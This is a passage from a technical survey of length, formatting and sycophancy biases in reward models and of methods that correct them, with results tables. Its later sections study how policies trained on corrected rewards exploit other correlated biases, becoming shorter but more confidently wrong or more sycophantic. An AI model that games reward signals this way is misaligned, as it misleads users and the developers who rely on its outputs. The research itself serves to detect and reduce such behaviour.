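A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. It is trained on labels that mark each step as correct or incorrect, not on choices between answers. This makes the direct length effect easier to define, because padding a correct step leaves it correct and should not change its score. Zheng and colleagues had a language model lengthen steps without changing their content, and an existing process reward model gave the longer versions higher scores.

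CoLD trains a 7-billion-parameter process reward model together with a 0.5-billion-parameter bias estimator. Penalties push the main model's correlation with step length towards zero and strengthen the estimator's. To guard against the leakage described earlier, CoLD randomly replaces tokens in the step before the estimator reads it. Without this noise, accuracy fell by about two points on both test sets.

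At test time the reward is

r · σ(b) − c · σ(b) − α · length

where r is the main model's score, between 0 and 1, b is the estimator's output, and c and α are constants. The first two terms combine to σ(b) · (r − c). With c = 1.1, a value that worked fairly well for all the models they tested, the bracket is always negative, so a higher bias estimate always lowers the reward. The size of the reduction depends on the step. Raising σ(b) from 0.3 to 0.4 costs a step with r = 0.95 only 0.015, but costs one with r = 0.1 a full 0.1. Unlike a product of experts, CoLD therefore penalises apparent verbosity much more in steps that look wrong.

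The training formula has a problem similar to the one in Shen and colleagues' paper. It applies another sigmoid to r · σ(b), which is already between 0 and 1, so the predicted probability that a step is correct would always be between 50% and 73%. The code may use unbounded scores instead.

To evaluate CoLD, Zheng and colleagues gave the reward model 16 solutions to each problem and checked the one it ranked highest. Eight were original solutions, and eight were longer versions that repeated each step or reworded it at greater length. In a manual check of 300 rewrites, 95.3% kept the original meaning. Each cell gives the average accuracy on two mathematics test sets, MATH500 and GSM-Plus, and the average length of the selected solution.

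| Solutions written by | Ordinary | Length penalty | Shen and colleagues' method | ALBM | CoLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 57.9%, 440 | 58.2%, 398 | 59.2%, 369 | 57.6%, 480 | 61.5%, 258 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 48.2%, 445 | 48.4%, 381 | 46.3%, 391 | 43.8%, 498 | 49.3%, 308 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 44.8%, 350 | 44.7%, 328 | 43.9%, 320 | 40.9%, 418 | 45.9%, 276 |

The test itself causes part of the drop in length, because a reward model can select shorter solutions just by preferring an original to its padded copy. Accuracy is more informative, since padding a solution normally doesn't change whether it is correct. CoLD raised accuracy by 3.6 points with Llama's solutions and by about one point with the others. In a later test on MATH500 with a much stronger solver, Qwen3-Next-80B, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.4%.

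With Llama's solutions, adding a separately trained bias estimator to an existing reward model raised accuracy only from 57.9% to 58.2%. Training the two together raised it to 60.7%, and adding the length penalty brought it to 61.5%. The penalty has to be small. At the chosen α of 0.0001, a step of 100 tokens loses 0.01, but when α was 0.01, accuracy dropped to 56.8%, below the ordinary model. The chosen α also gave the best average on these same test sets for all three solvers, so the reported gains may be somewhat optimistic.

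Shen and colleagues' method improved accuracy with one solver but reduced it with the other two, and ALBM reduced it with all three. Both methods were designed for preferences between whole answers. A process reward model judges steps that often contain a single calculation, where extra length is less likely to reflect extra help for the reader.

### Limiting what the hidden state reveals

DIR attacks the cue inside the reward model. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another, whatever the shape of the relation. For each pair, a small classifier q looks at Δh, the difference between the reward model's hidden states for the chosen and the rejected answer. It predicts a label b, such as whether the chosen answer is the longer one. The estimate of the mutual information over a batch is

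average of [log q(b | Δh) − average of log q(b′ | Δh) over all labels b′ in the batch]

If the two labels are equally common and the classifier always gives the true label a probability of 0.9, the estimate is 1.10. If the classifier can only guess, the estimate is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and updating the reward model, whose loss is the usual pairwise loss plus λ times this estimate.

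Mendelson and Belinkov found that a product of experts could make a cue easier to read from a model's internal representation. DIR is designed to remove the cue instead, since a score cannot depend on length if the hidden state contains no information about it. In practice, the penalty applies only to information that a two-layer classifier can detect. It also removes legitimate information wherever the longer answer tends to be better.

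*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* reports that DIR modestly reduced the correlation between score and length on RM-Bench, from 0.533 for an ordinary reward model to 0.468. The chosen answers in the training pairs were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the pairs did not obviously encourage a preference for length. Part of the remaining correlation may reflect content.

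Strengthening the penalty by raising λ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on RM-Bench's hard setting, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, from 47.9% to 64.4%. In the easy setting, where the correct answer has the more attractive style, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 74.9%. Total accuracy rose by less than a point, so most of the change was a shift in the model's preference for style rather than an improvement in its ability to identify correct answers. Accuracy on RewardBench, a more general test, dropped substantially. The trial used λ = 1 for its main results.

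With that setting, PPO with DIR's reward produced shorter answers and a higher win rate. When training started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answers to the ArenaHard prompts averaged 679 tokens with DIR, 722 with ALBM and 754 with the baseline. The length-controlled win rate against a GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval was 19.7% for DIR, 11.4% for Shen and colleagues' method and 10.6% for ALBM. DIR also raised the average score on nine benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning from 62.8 to 66.2, but more than three quarters of that gain came from TriviaQA, a trivia test. The average gain on the other eight was 0.9 points.

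The same method can handle cues that have no length or count, as long as each pair has a label for the cue. To imitate flattery, the DIR trial put "Yes, you are right." in front of answers in 40% of a training set, choosing the preferred answer in 70% of those cases. In the test pairs, the sentence was added only to rejected answers. The ordinary reward model got 82.6% of these pairs right, and DIR got 88.6%. DIR was also three points more accurate on unaltered pairs, so about half of its six-point gain was not specific to flattery.

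Correcting for length and flattery together was harder than correcting for one of them. A reward model with both penalties scored 84.4% on the flattery test, keeping less than a third of the gain from penalising flattery alone. When the flattering sentence appeared in 80% of the training data, the combined model kept most of the gain. In both cases, its scores correlated with length less than the ordinary model's did, but slightly more than those of a model with only the length penalty.

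Of the six methods, only DIR has results for formatting. To 71,600 ordinary pairs, the trial added pairs in which both answers had the same text but one was in bold or arranged as a list. The formatted copy was always labelled as better. These added pairs made up about 2% of the training data. The table shows how often each reward model then preferred a formatted copy to a plain copy of the same text, where 50% is ideal, and its average accuracy on four parts of RewardBench. Format decoupling, a method from *From Lists to Emojis*, penalises correlation with formatting.

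| Training | Prefers bold | Prefers list | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary, without the added pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |
| Format decoupling | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7% |
| DIR | 51.2% | 52.0% | 88.7% |

Both corrections removed almost all of a very strong bias. DIR's lead on RewardBench is less certain. Leaving out the added pairs lowered accuracy by six points, but they made up only 2% of the data and their labels were arbitrary, so it is hard to see why removing them would matter that much. If training runs vary that much for other reasons, a three-point lead may not mean much. The task was also easier than what developers usually face. Because the paired texts were identical, every preference for formatting could be counted as an error, whereas formatting in ordinary comparisons is sometimes useful.

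## Subtracting the bias from a finished reward model

Developers often use a reward model that someone else trained and may lack the data or computing power to retrain it. They can still correct its scores. Some corrections need only the score and length of each answer, while others change the model's activations or the weights of its last layer.

### A fixed penalty for length

The simplest correction subtracts the same amount for every character or token:

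corrected score = r(x, y) − α · length(y)

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tested a length penalty of α = 0.001 per character, a value from earlier work. An answer 500 characters longer than its rival then loses half a point. How much that matters depends on the reward model's score scale. The penalty hardly affected the implicit rewards from DPO-trained policies, which are usually large, but it can overwhelm a reward model with small score differences. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, two reward models each picked the best and worst of five answers. Without a penalty, the best answer was the longer of the two in 55% of cases for GRM-Gemma2-2B and 63% for FsfairX. With α = 0.001, these figures fell to 26% and 41%, so both models favoured shorter answers.

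The right α also depends on how much the answers differ in length. In RewardBench, 60% of pairs differ by less than 600 characters, compared with under 40% in AlpacaEval, so the same α changes more of AlpacaEval's comparisons. Developers therefore have to tune α for each reward model and each use. A positive α has the wrong sign for models that already penalise padding, which included four of the five that Fein and colleagues tested.

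### Estimating the bias from the scores

Huang and colleagues use the reward model's own scores to decide how much to subtract. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(length(y))

They then estimate the bias at each length as the average score of answers of about that length, written r̂. The corrected difference between two answers is

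Δr* = Δr − [r̂(length A) − r̂(length B)]

To compute r̂ at a given length, they use local regression. With large datasets, it takes the third of all answers closest to that length, fits a straight line to their scores and reads off the line's value there. Closer answers count for more:

weight = [1 − (distance / largest distance)³]³

A few further rounds reduce the weight of answers with unusual scores.

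Suppose answer A has 1,000 characters and a score of 0.9. Its neighbours have 800 characters with a score of 0.5 and 1,200 characters with a score of 1.0, and the largest distance is 400 characters. The neighbours each get a weight of 0.67 and A itself gets 1. Because the neighbours lie symmetrically around A, the line's value at 1,000 characters is simply the weighted average:

r̂(1,000) = (0.67 · 0.5 + 1 · 0.9 + 0.67 · 1.0) / 2.34 = 0.81

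Answer B, to the same prompt, is 400 characters long and scores 0.6, compared with an average of 0.2 for that length. Before correction, A scores 0.3 higher than B, which gives a 57% preference for A. After correction, A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.4, which gives a 58% preference for B. The preference reverses because B scores well for a short answer, while A is about average for its length.

Correcting 300,000 answers takes about 30 seconds on one CPU, and a few hundred answers are enough for a useful estimate of the bias. The method also works for a judge that gives only preference probabilities. Developers convert each probability to a logit and regress the logit on the difference in length between the two answers.

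Unlike a bias-only model, the regression is fitted to the reward model's scores instead of the annotators' choices, so it can detect a bias that the annotators did not have. But it assumes that the true rewards of short and long answers are equal on average. Where longer answers tend to be better, it also subtracts reward given for their content, like the least-squares residual in the earlier worked example. The regression also pools scores across prompts. In such pooled scores, even the newer reward models that penalise padding give higher scores to longer texts, so subtracting this length effect would probably strengthen the penalty on padding.

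On RewardBench, the regression raised the scores of 33 reward models by 2.93 points on average, or 3.11 when Huang and colleagues applied the fixed penalty first. The average absolute rank correlation with length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Such corrections have an advantage on RewardBench, though, because always picking the shorter answer gets 60% of its pairs right, and 90% of its hard chat pairs. The best average result came from subtracting 1.4 times the estimated bias, which would make most of the models prefer shorter answers.

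Training policies on the corrected scores is a more convincing test. Huang and colleagues scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then used DPO to train policies on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. The table shows each policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval and its average output length in characters.

| Policy and reward model | Win rate, original scores | Win rate, corrected | Length, original scores | Length, corrected |
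|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8% | 51.4% | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM-Llama3-8B | 41.0% | 50.5% | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8% | 69.5% | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM-Llama3-8B | 63.2% | 70.5% | 2,106 | 1,780 |

The win rate rose by seven to ten points in all four cases. Subtracting only part of the estimated bias generally gave smaller gains, so developers can adjust the strength of the correction gradually.

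The same regression can correct for counts of headers, lists and bold phrases. Correcting for Markdown alone raised RewardBench scores by 1.86 points on average. Correcting for length and Markdown together raised them by 2.58, less than correcting for length alone. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because length and Markdown may be correlated, and because the regression gives them equal importance when selecting similar answers.

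### The same idea in leaderboards

Leaderboards face a similar problem when judges or voters favour long answers. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, by Dubois and colleagues, handles it with a logistic regression that predicts whether the judge will prefer a model's answer to the reference answer:

logit = model term + w · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + prompt term

The model term represents the model's strength relative to the reference, and the prompt term accounts for the prompt's difficulty. Once the regression is fitted, the method sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all prompts. If a model's logit on a prompt is 0.4 and the length term contributes 0.5, removing that term lowers the logit to −0.1 and the predicted chance of winning from 60% to 48%.

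Chatbot Arena's style control works the same way, but its data are votes between many pairs of chatbots. LMSYS adds the style differences z to an ordinary Bradley–Terry regression:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

Each chatbot has a strength β, and γ contains the weights for length, headers, bold text and lists. The leaderboard ranks chatbots by β alone. When LMSYS introduced this ranking in August 2024, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

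Both regressions estimate the effect of length and the strength of the chatbots together. Fitting a length-only model first and freezing it gives different estimates whenever stronger chatbots write longer answers. Suppose a strong chatbot has a true advantage of 1.0 over a weak one, voters add 0.4 for the longer answer, and the strong chatbot writes the longer answer in 80% of battles.

| Method | Weight for the longer answer | Strong chatbot's advantage |
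|---|---|---|
| No correction | none | 1.21 |
| Length-only model fitted first, then frozen | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Both fitted together | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Longer answers win 71% of the time. The length-only model fits all of this advantage as an effect of length, although much of it comes from the strong chatbot. The joint regression can separate the two effects because the strong chatbot wrote the shorter answer in 20% of battles.

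Joint fitting works here because β is a single number for each chatbot and cannot represent the length of a particular answer. A reward model can represent length, so fitting it jointly with a length term leaves undetermined how much of the length effect each one captures, as with Shen and colleagues' bias expert. The leaderboard regressions also don't provide a reward function. As Huang and colleagues point out, AlpacaEval's regression requires information about which model wrote each answer and which prompt it answered, which is not available for reward correction in general.

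Even joint fitting cannot separate length from quality among one chatbot's own answers. LMSYS notes that a step-by-step explanation, for example, could make an answer both longer and better, and proposes randomised trials to separate the two.

Arena still corrects for style in this way. It uses the Bradley–Terry model partly because extra features are easy to add, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The company, then called LMArena, released its ranking code, including the extension for style control, as an open-source package described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit the default for its search leaderboard in August 2025 while it studied style there, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat. The changelog also records that in May 2026, Arena added two features to the fit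 for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards, one to account for a preference for the answer on the left and one to account for an advantage for models from the same organisation as the earlier turns of the conversation. Arena had noticed both biases after it began turning some one-to-one chats into battles.

### Removing a direction from the hidden state

Reward models usually compute the score from a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in this space that represents verbosity and remove it. They use the concise and verbose correct solutions to grade-school math problems from their tests of length bias:

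1. Run the reward model on both solutions to each problem and record the last layer's hidden state at the final token.
2. Subtract the average hidden state of the concise solutions from that of the verbose ones, and scale the result to length one. This gives the probe p.
3. For each new answer, remove the part of its hidden state h that lies along p:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

If the score is a linear function of the hidden state, w · h plus a constant, this changes the score by −(w · p)(p · h). Answers further along the verbose direction lose reward if the model favoured verbosity (w · p is positive) and gain it if the model penalised verbosity (w · p is negative), so developers don't need to choose the sign of the correction. The probe also comes closer to the direct effect of length than a regression on all scores does, because the paired solutions answer the same question and are both correct.

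The RewardBench 2 results fit this account. For DeBERTa, which favours long answers, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which penalises padding, it rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305. Average accuracy across the five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues accept any loss below five points, which is a generous margin.

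They used the same method for hedging. Before correction, putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer lowered accuracy by about 23% on average, and removing the hedging direction reduced this drop in every model. They also measured the correlation between a reward model's preferred confidence label (low, medium or high) and whether the answer was correct. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, whose preference for confident statements evidently carried useful information. Removing half of each component left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged.

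The method did not work well against sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to questions that each reward model could answer correctly without one. When the suggestion was wrong, the models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing an agreement direction could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Each reward model also gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text typical of certain language models, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in the strongest cases. Fein and colleagues argue that removing a single direction is unlikely to eliminate this bias, because it depends on the prompt and is mixed up with content.

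### Changing neurons and sparse features

CIRM, the method from *Debiasing Reward Models*, works on individual neurons throughout the network. For each of the five cues that the paper counts, such as length and bold text, it selects the neurons whose activations have the most positive and most negative correlations with that cue. When the reward model scores a new answer, CIRM sets these neurons to their median values, so they no longer respond to differences between answers. Other neurons may still carry the same information.

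The correlations and medians came from a sample of 500 RewardBench examples. The number of neurons to fix for each cue came from a search on the same examples, and amounted to 1.7% of all neurons in GRM-Gemma2-2B but only 0.085% in FsfairX. With so few neurons fixed, FsfairX preferred the longer answer in 63.4% of its best-and-worst pairs, almost the same as the 63.2% before. The length-controlled win rates of policies trained on its choices still rose by about two points. A weaker preference for length cannot explain this gain, which may come from other cues or from chance.

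*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as the asterisks around bold text. Researchers have published sparse autoencoders for some open language models, and *SteerRM* reuses them on reward models built from those language models.

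To find the formatting features, Sun and colleagues had a language model write 500 answers in Markdown and then remove the markup without changing the words. They looked for features that were consistently more active for the Markdown version and kept the top ten. When the reward model scores an answer, SteerRM sets these features to zero and reconstructs the hidden state from the rest. It edits only the first ten layers, because reconstruction became unreliable in later ones.

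The table compares these methods on RM-Bench, including its normal setting, where both answers have the same style. Each figure is the change in accuracy, in points, and the SteerRM row is an average over six reward models.

| Correction | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length penalty | GRM-Gemma2-2B | −2.7 | +0.1 | +5.6 |
| Fixed length penalty | FsfairX | −6.0 | +1.4 | +9.7 |
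| CIRM | GRM-Gemma2-2B | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| CIRM | FsfairX | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| SteerRM | Six based on Llama 3.1 | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 |

The normal setting best shows whether a correction harms the reward model's judgement of content, because style cannot help there. CIRM does little harm but also removes little bias. The fixed penalty shifts the balance between easy and hard pairs about as much as SteerRM does, with no loss in the normal setting. The comparison is indirect because the reward models differ, but it gives little reason to expect a more complex method to do better on this benchmark.

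Sun and colleagues also tested a method without the sparse autoencoder. They averaged the difference between the hidden states of Markdown and plain answers and subtracted that average from every hidden state. Average accuracy dropped from about 70% to between 48% and 60%. They attribute the drop to format and content sharing the same directions. Another explanation is that they subtracted the same vector from both answers. In a linear model, that would lower both scores equally and leave the bias unchanged, so the subtraction may mainly have pushed hidden states outside their usual range. Fein and colleagues' projection removes a different amount from each answer, and it lowered accuracy by less than a point. Sun and colleagues' experiment therefore does not show that developers need a sparse autoencoder.

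Formatting features should come from the reward model that needs correcting. Sun and colleagues applied features found in a Skywork model to a Tulu reward model with the same base. Accuracy rose from 34% to 62% in the hard setting, but fell from 92% to 54% in the easy setting and from 74% to 63% in the normal one.

### Editing the reward head

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, change only the reward head, the final layer that turns the hidden state into a score. They prepare edits for seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. BiasReducer first trains an encoder to detect each attribute in the hidden state, using text measurements such as word counts and, for most attributes, rewritten answers with more or less of the attribute. It then computes the covariance C between the hidden state and the detector's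 output, and edits the head's weights w:

w′ = w − λ · [(w · C) / (C · C)] · C

The new score's covariance with the detector's output is 1 − λ times the old score's. At λ = 1, the score no longer correlates with the attribute on the source data, which is also the aim of Huang and colleagues' regression. Both methods risk removing some of the reward for quality where the attribute accompanies it. BiasReducer limits this risk by choosing, for each attribute, the λ that changes scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preference pairs within a fixed limit.

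For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the edits by how strongly the original scores vary with each attribute and how much each edit would change the scores. It needs the answers but not the annotators' choices. With 100 answers per subset, its selection matched the one it made with the full dataset 89% of the time. One version applies only the top edit, and the other combines up to four.

The combined version raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard setting of RM-Bench, from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. Further training on data augmented as in *RRM* raised accuracy by between four and five points on each benchmark. These benchmarks concentrate on cases where style misleads. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which the answer voters rejected was at least 30% longer than the other and had at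 least as much formatting, so a rule that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%. The gains show that the edits weaken the preference for style, but a reward overcorrected against style would also score well.

Policy training gives better evidence. Liu and colleagues trained each of two policies twice with reinforcement learning, once with the original reward model and once with the edited one, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the answers. With the edited reward, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 285 words instead of 331, and their quality rating rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10. Llama-3.2-3B's answers shrank from 318 to 291 words, and their rating barely changed. Sycophancy ratings fell for both policies. This drop does not contradict Fein and colleagues' result, because a lower rating does not show whether a policy still agrees with users who are right.

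### What each method needs and what it may remove

| Method | What developers need | What it may remove |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | A value of α tuned to the reward model and the answers | Credit for useful detail |
| Local regression | Scores and lengths of a few hundred answers | Any quality that goes with length |
| Linear probe | Pairs that differ in the cue, and access to hidden states | Useful information in the same direction |
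| CIRM | A count for each cue, preference pairs for tuning, and access to neurons | Anything else the chosen neurons detect |
| SteerRM | Pairs that differ in the cue, and a sparse autoencoder for the base model | Credit for helpful structure |
| BiasReducer | Named attributes, rewritten answers, tens of thousands of preference pairs, and answers from the new dataset | Any quality that goes with the attribute, within an accuracy budget |

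All six methods require developers to name the bias first. BiasReducer chooses biases automatically, but only from a list of seven. The methods differ more in whether their data can separate a cue, such as length, from the content that usually comes with it. Pairs of answers with the same content can do this if the rewriting changes only the cue, but scores and counts from ordinary answers cannot.

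Developers without access to the reward model's hidden states can also use pairs of original and padded answers. They can have a language model lengthen a few hundred answers without adding content, score both versions with the reward model, and fit a curve relating the change in score to the change in length. Subtracting that curve would remove the effect of padding on the score and keep most of the credit that longer answers get for additional content.

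## Testing whether the correction worked

It is easiest to start testing a corrected reward model on existing answers, because scoring a few thousand of them takes minutes and requires no policy training. The scores show whether the correction changed the model's preference for length, but not what a policy will do when it optimises the corrected score.

### What a fixed test set can show

Developers usually report the correlation between score and length. This correlation is more informative when calculated within prompts, by first subtracting the average score and average length of all answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, so a correlation that comes from differences between prompts doesn't affect its choices. Plots of average score against length also include these differences. Zhao and colleagues found a flatter curve after their correction, but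 they averaged scores in length bins 25 tokens wide, each of which mixed answers to different prompts.

Developers should measure accuracy separately on pairs where the chosen response is longer and pairs where it is shorter, because overall accuracy hides changes in each. They should compare both accuracies with those of an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, but shouldn't expect the two accuracies to be equal. In the earlier worked example, the overcorrected reward lost more accuracy on longer-chosen pairs for each point it gained on shorter-chosen pairs than an exact correction would. A large loss relative to the gain is therefore a warning sign of overcorrection.

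Developers can measure the direct effect of length by pairing a few hundred answers with padded versions of the same quality and counting how often the reward model prefers the padded one. With 400 pairs, a neutral model would usually choose it between 45% and 55% of the time. A result of 62% means the correction removed too little of the bias, and 35% means it probably subtracted too much, unless the padding made the answers noticeably worse. A second set should pair complete answers with truncated ones. If the preference for complete answers falls from 95% before the correction to 85% after it, the correction is also removing credit for content.

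### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens when a policy optimises a reward corrected for length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was the score from Skywork-Llama-8B minus a fixed penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They trained four runs at each penalty, with different random seeds, for 600 steps each.

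They then asked the policies 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and had them state the probability that each answer was correct. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, served as a control for general ability. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Discrimination is the chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last row gives the share of correct answers that a policy changed to incorrect ones when the user pushed back.

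| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Discrimination | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Gives up correct answers | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

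The penalty shortened answers as intended, but with the 8-point penalty the policy also got far more trivia questions wrong, while its stated confidence rose slightly. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed this. Training without a penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the decline in accuracy. At 8 points, the changes in length, confidence, accuracy, calibration and discrimination are all statistically significant. At 4 points, the reduction in length is significant, but the changes in confidence and calibration are borderline at best.

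Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where removing one bias from a reward makes the policy exploit another, correlated one. They propose a plausible way this could happen with a length penalty. The penalty discourages hedges such as "I'm not certain, but" because they add words, and reward models already tend to give confident answers higher scores.

The confidence result is less secure than the accuracy result. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but only 0.04 of that came from higher confidence. The rest came from lower accuracy. Stating more confidence does not make an answer wrong, so something else must also have changed. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the penalised policy refused more questions, or whether the reward model's preference for confidence had more influence after the correction. They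 also tested only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The 95% interval for accuracy at 8 points runs from 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions, most of that width must come from differences between the four runs.

A fixed penalty also differs from a bias-only model, which fits the size of the subtraction to annotators' choices. If score differences are Bradley–Terry logits, a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens multiplies the odds against an answer 100 tokens longer by almost 3,000. The length-only model for Stack multiplied the odds by about 1.5. Training without a penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, although a 256-token limit left little room for growth. The 8-point penalty cut 34 tokens, and the reward model already penalised padding in the mathematics test by Fein and colleagues. The experiment therefore shows the damage that a large and probably unnecessary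 length correction can do. A well-fitted correction might do much less, but nobody has tested one in the same way.

Other evidence suggests tracking refusals and sycophancy as well as confidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues in which policies trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training, apparently because they became too quick to refuse. Lamparth's team also analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts whose posters had behaved badly, according to other users. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, although the GRPO runs showed no significant change in it.

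### Success, substitution, overcorrection and no effect

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy optimised on the original reward with one optimised on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether any unwanted feature besides the targeted one changed.

| True quality | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
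| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The 8-point penalty counts as a harmful substitution when TriviaQA accuracy is the measure of quality and stated confidence is listed as an unwanted feature. If confidence were not listed, the same results would count as overcorrection. The definition also counts changes in either direction, so a correction that made a policy less overconfident would fall in the right-hand column. Developers should therefore report the direction of each change along with the label.

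Whether the correction works can also depend on the data used to fit it. A length correction may work when fitted to human choices but fail when fitted to a language model's choices, because humans and language models differ in how strongly they favour length.

### Why a fixed test set cannot separate the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from a fixed set of answers can always distinguish between success, substitution and overcorrection. The result applies to accuracy, calibration, correlation with length and any combination of them, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer.

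The proof uses a small example. Suppose the reward is length + confidence + quality, and only quality matters. The correction removes the length term. In the test set, the three features are uncorrelated. Now take four starting policies whose answers have normally distributed features with a standard deviation of one, but different correlations between them. Optimising a reward under a KL penalty of strength λ moves the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by λ. Removing the length term therefore changes the averages by

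change in confidence = −correlation(length, confidence) / λ

change in quality = −correlation(length, quality) / λ

where both correlations are those among the starting policy's answers. With λ = 1, the four policies give these results:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
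| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test answers are the same in every row, so every test score is the same. The outcome depends on how length correlates with other features in the starting policy's answers, and the test set contains no information about that. Adding test answers from the same source or measuring more of their features would not help. The published proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence, which makes confidence fall in the second and third rows. The negative correlation used here works equally well and fits a policy whose answers get longer when it hedges.

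The example relies on the test answers coming from a different source than the starting policy. When they come from the starting policy and λ is known, developers can weight each answer by exp(reward / λ) and estimate both changes without training anything. This stops working when the optimised policy writes answers the starting policy almost never produces. The theorem also requires bounded rewards and features, so the proof cuts off the extreme tails of the normal distributions.

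The result is about what a test can guarantee, and fixed tests may still be useful predictors. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Xueru Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised policies against them. The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and the quality of the resulting policies was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Refining the test, for instance by using more answers per prompt, raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

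A second theorem shows that developers can always identify the outcome if they know the average true quality and the average of every unwanted feature for both optimised policies. It assumes that both policies have reached the optimum for their reward, that no listed feature duplicates another, and that each feature can vary while the rest stay fixed. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by these averages. In practice, the averages come from samples, so Lamparth and colleagues count a change only if it exceeds a margin based on its standard error.

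The hardest part of this test is getting the inputs it requires. True quality is usually unknown, and a substitute measure can fail to show the damage, as MMLU did in the GRPO experiment. Averages can also hide changes that affect only some answers, such as when a policy becomes overconfident on hard questions and more cautious on easy ones.

### Two published corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two methods that correct a reward model after training, Huang and colleagues' regression on length and Fein and colleagues' linear probe. They generated 64 answers to each prompt with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, then used each of five reward models to select the best answer with and without a correction. They took the prompts from AlpacaEval and GSM8K and fitted each correction on separate prompts from the same source.

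On AlpacaEval, the regression worked as designed, reducing the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when computed over all prompts together. The results within prompts were different. The last two columns give the length-controlled win rate of the answers picked after each correction against those picked without one.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | After regression | After probe | Win rate, regression | Win rate, probe |
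|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
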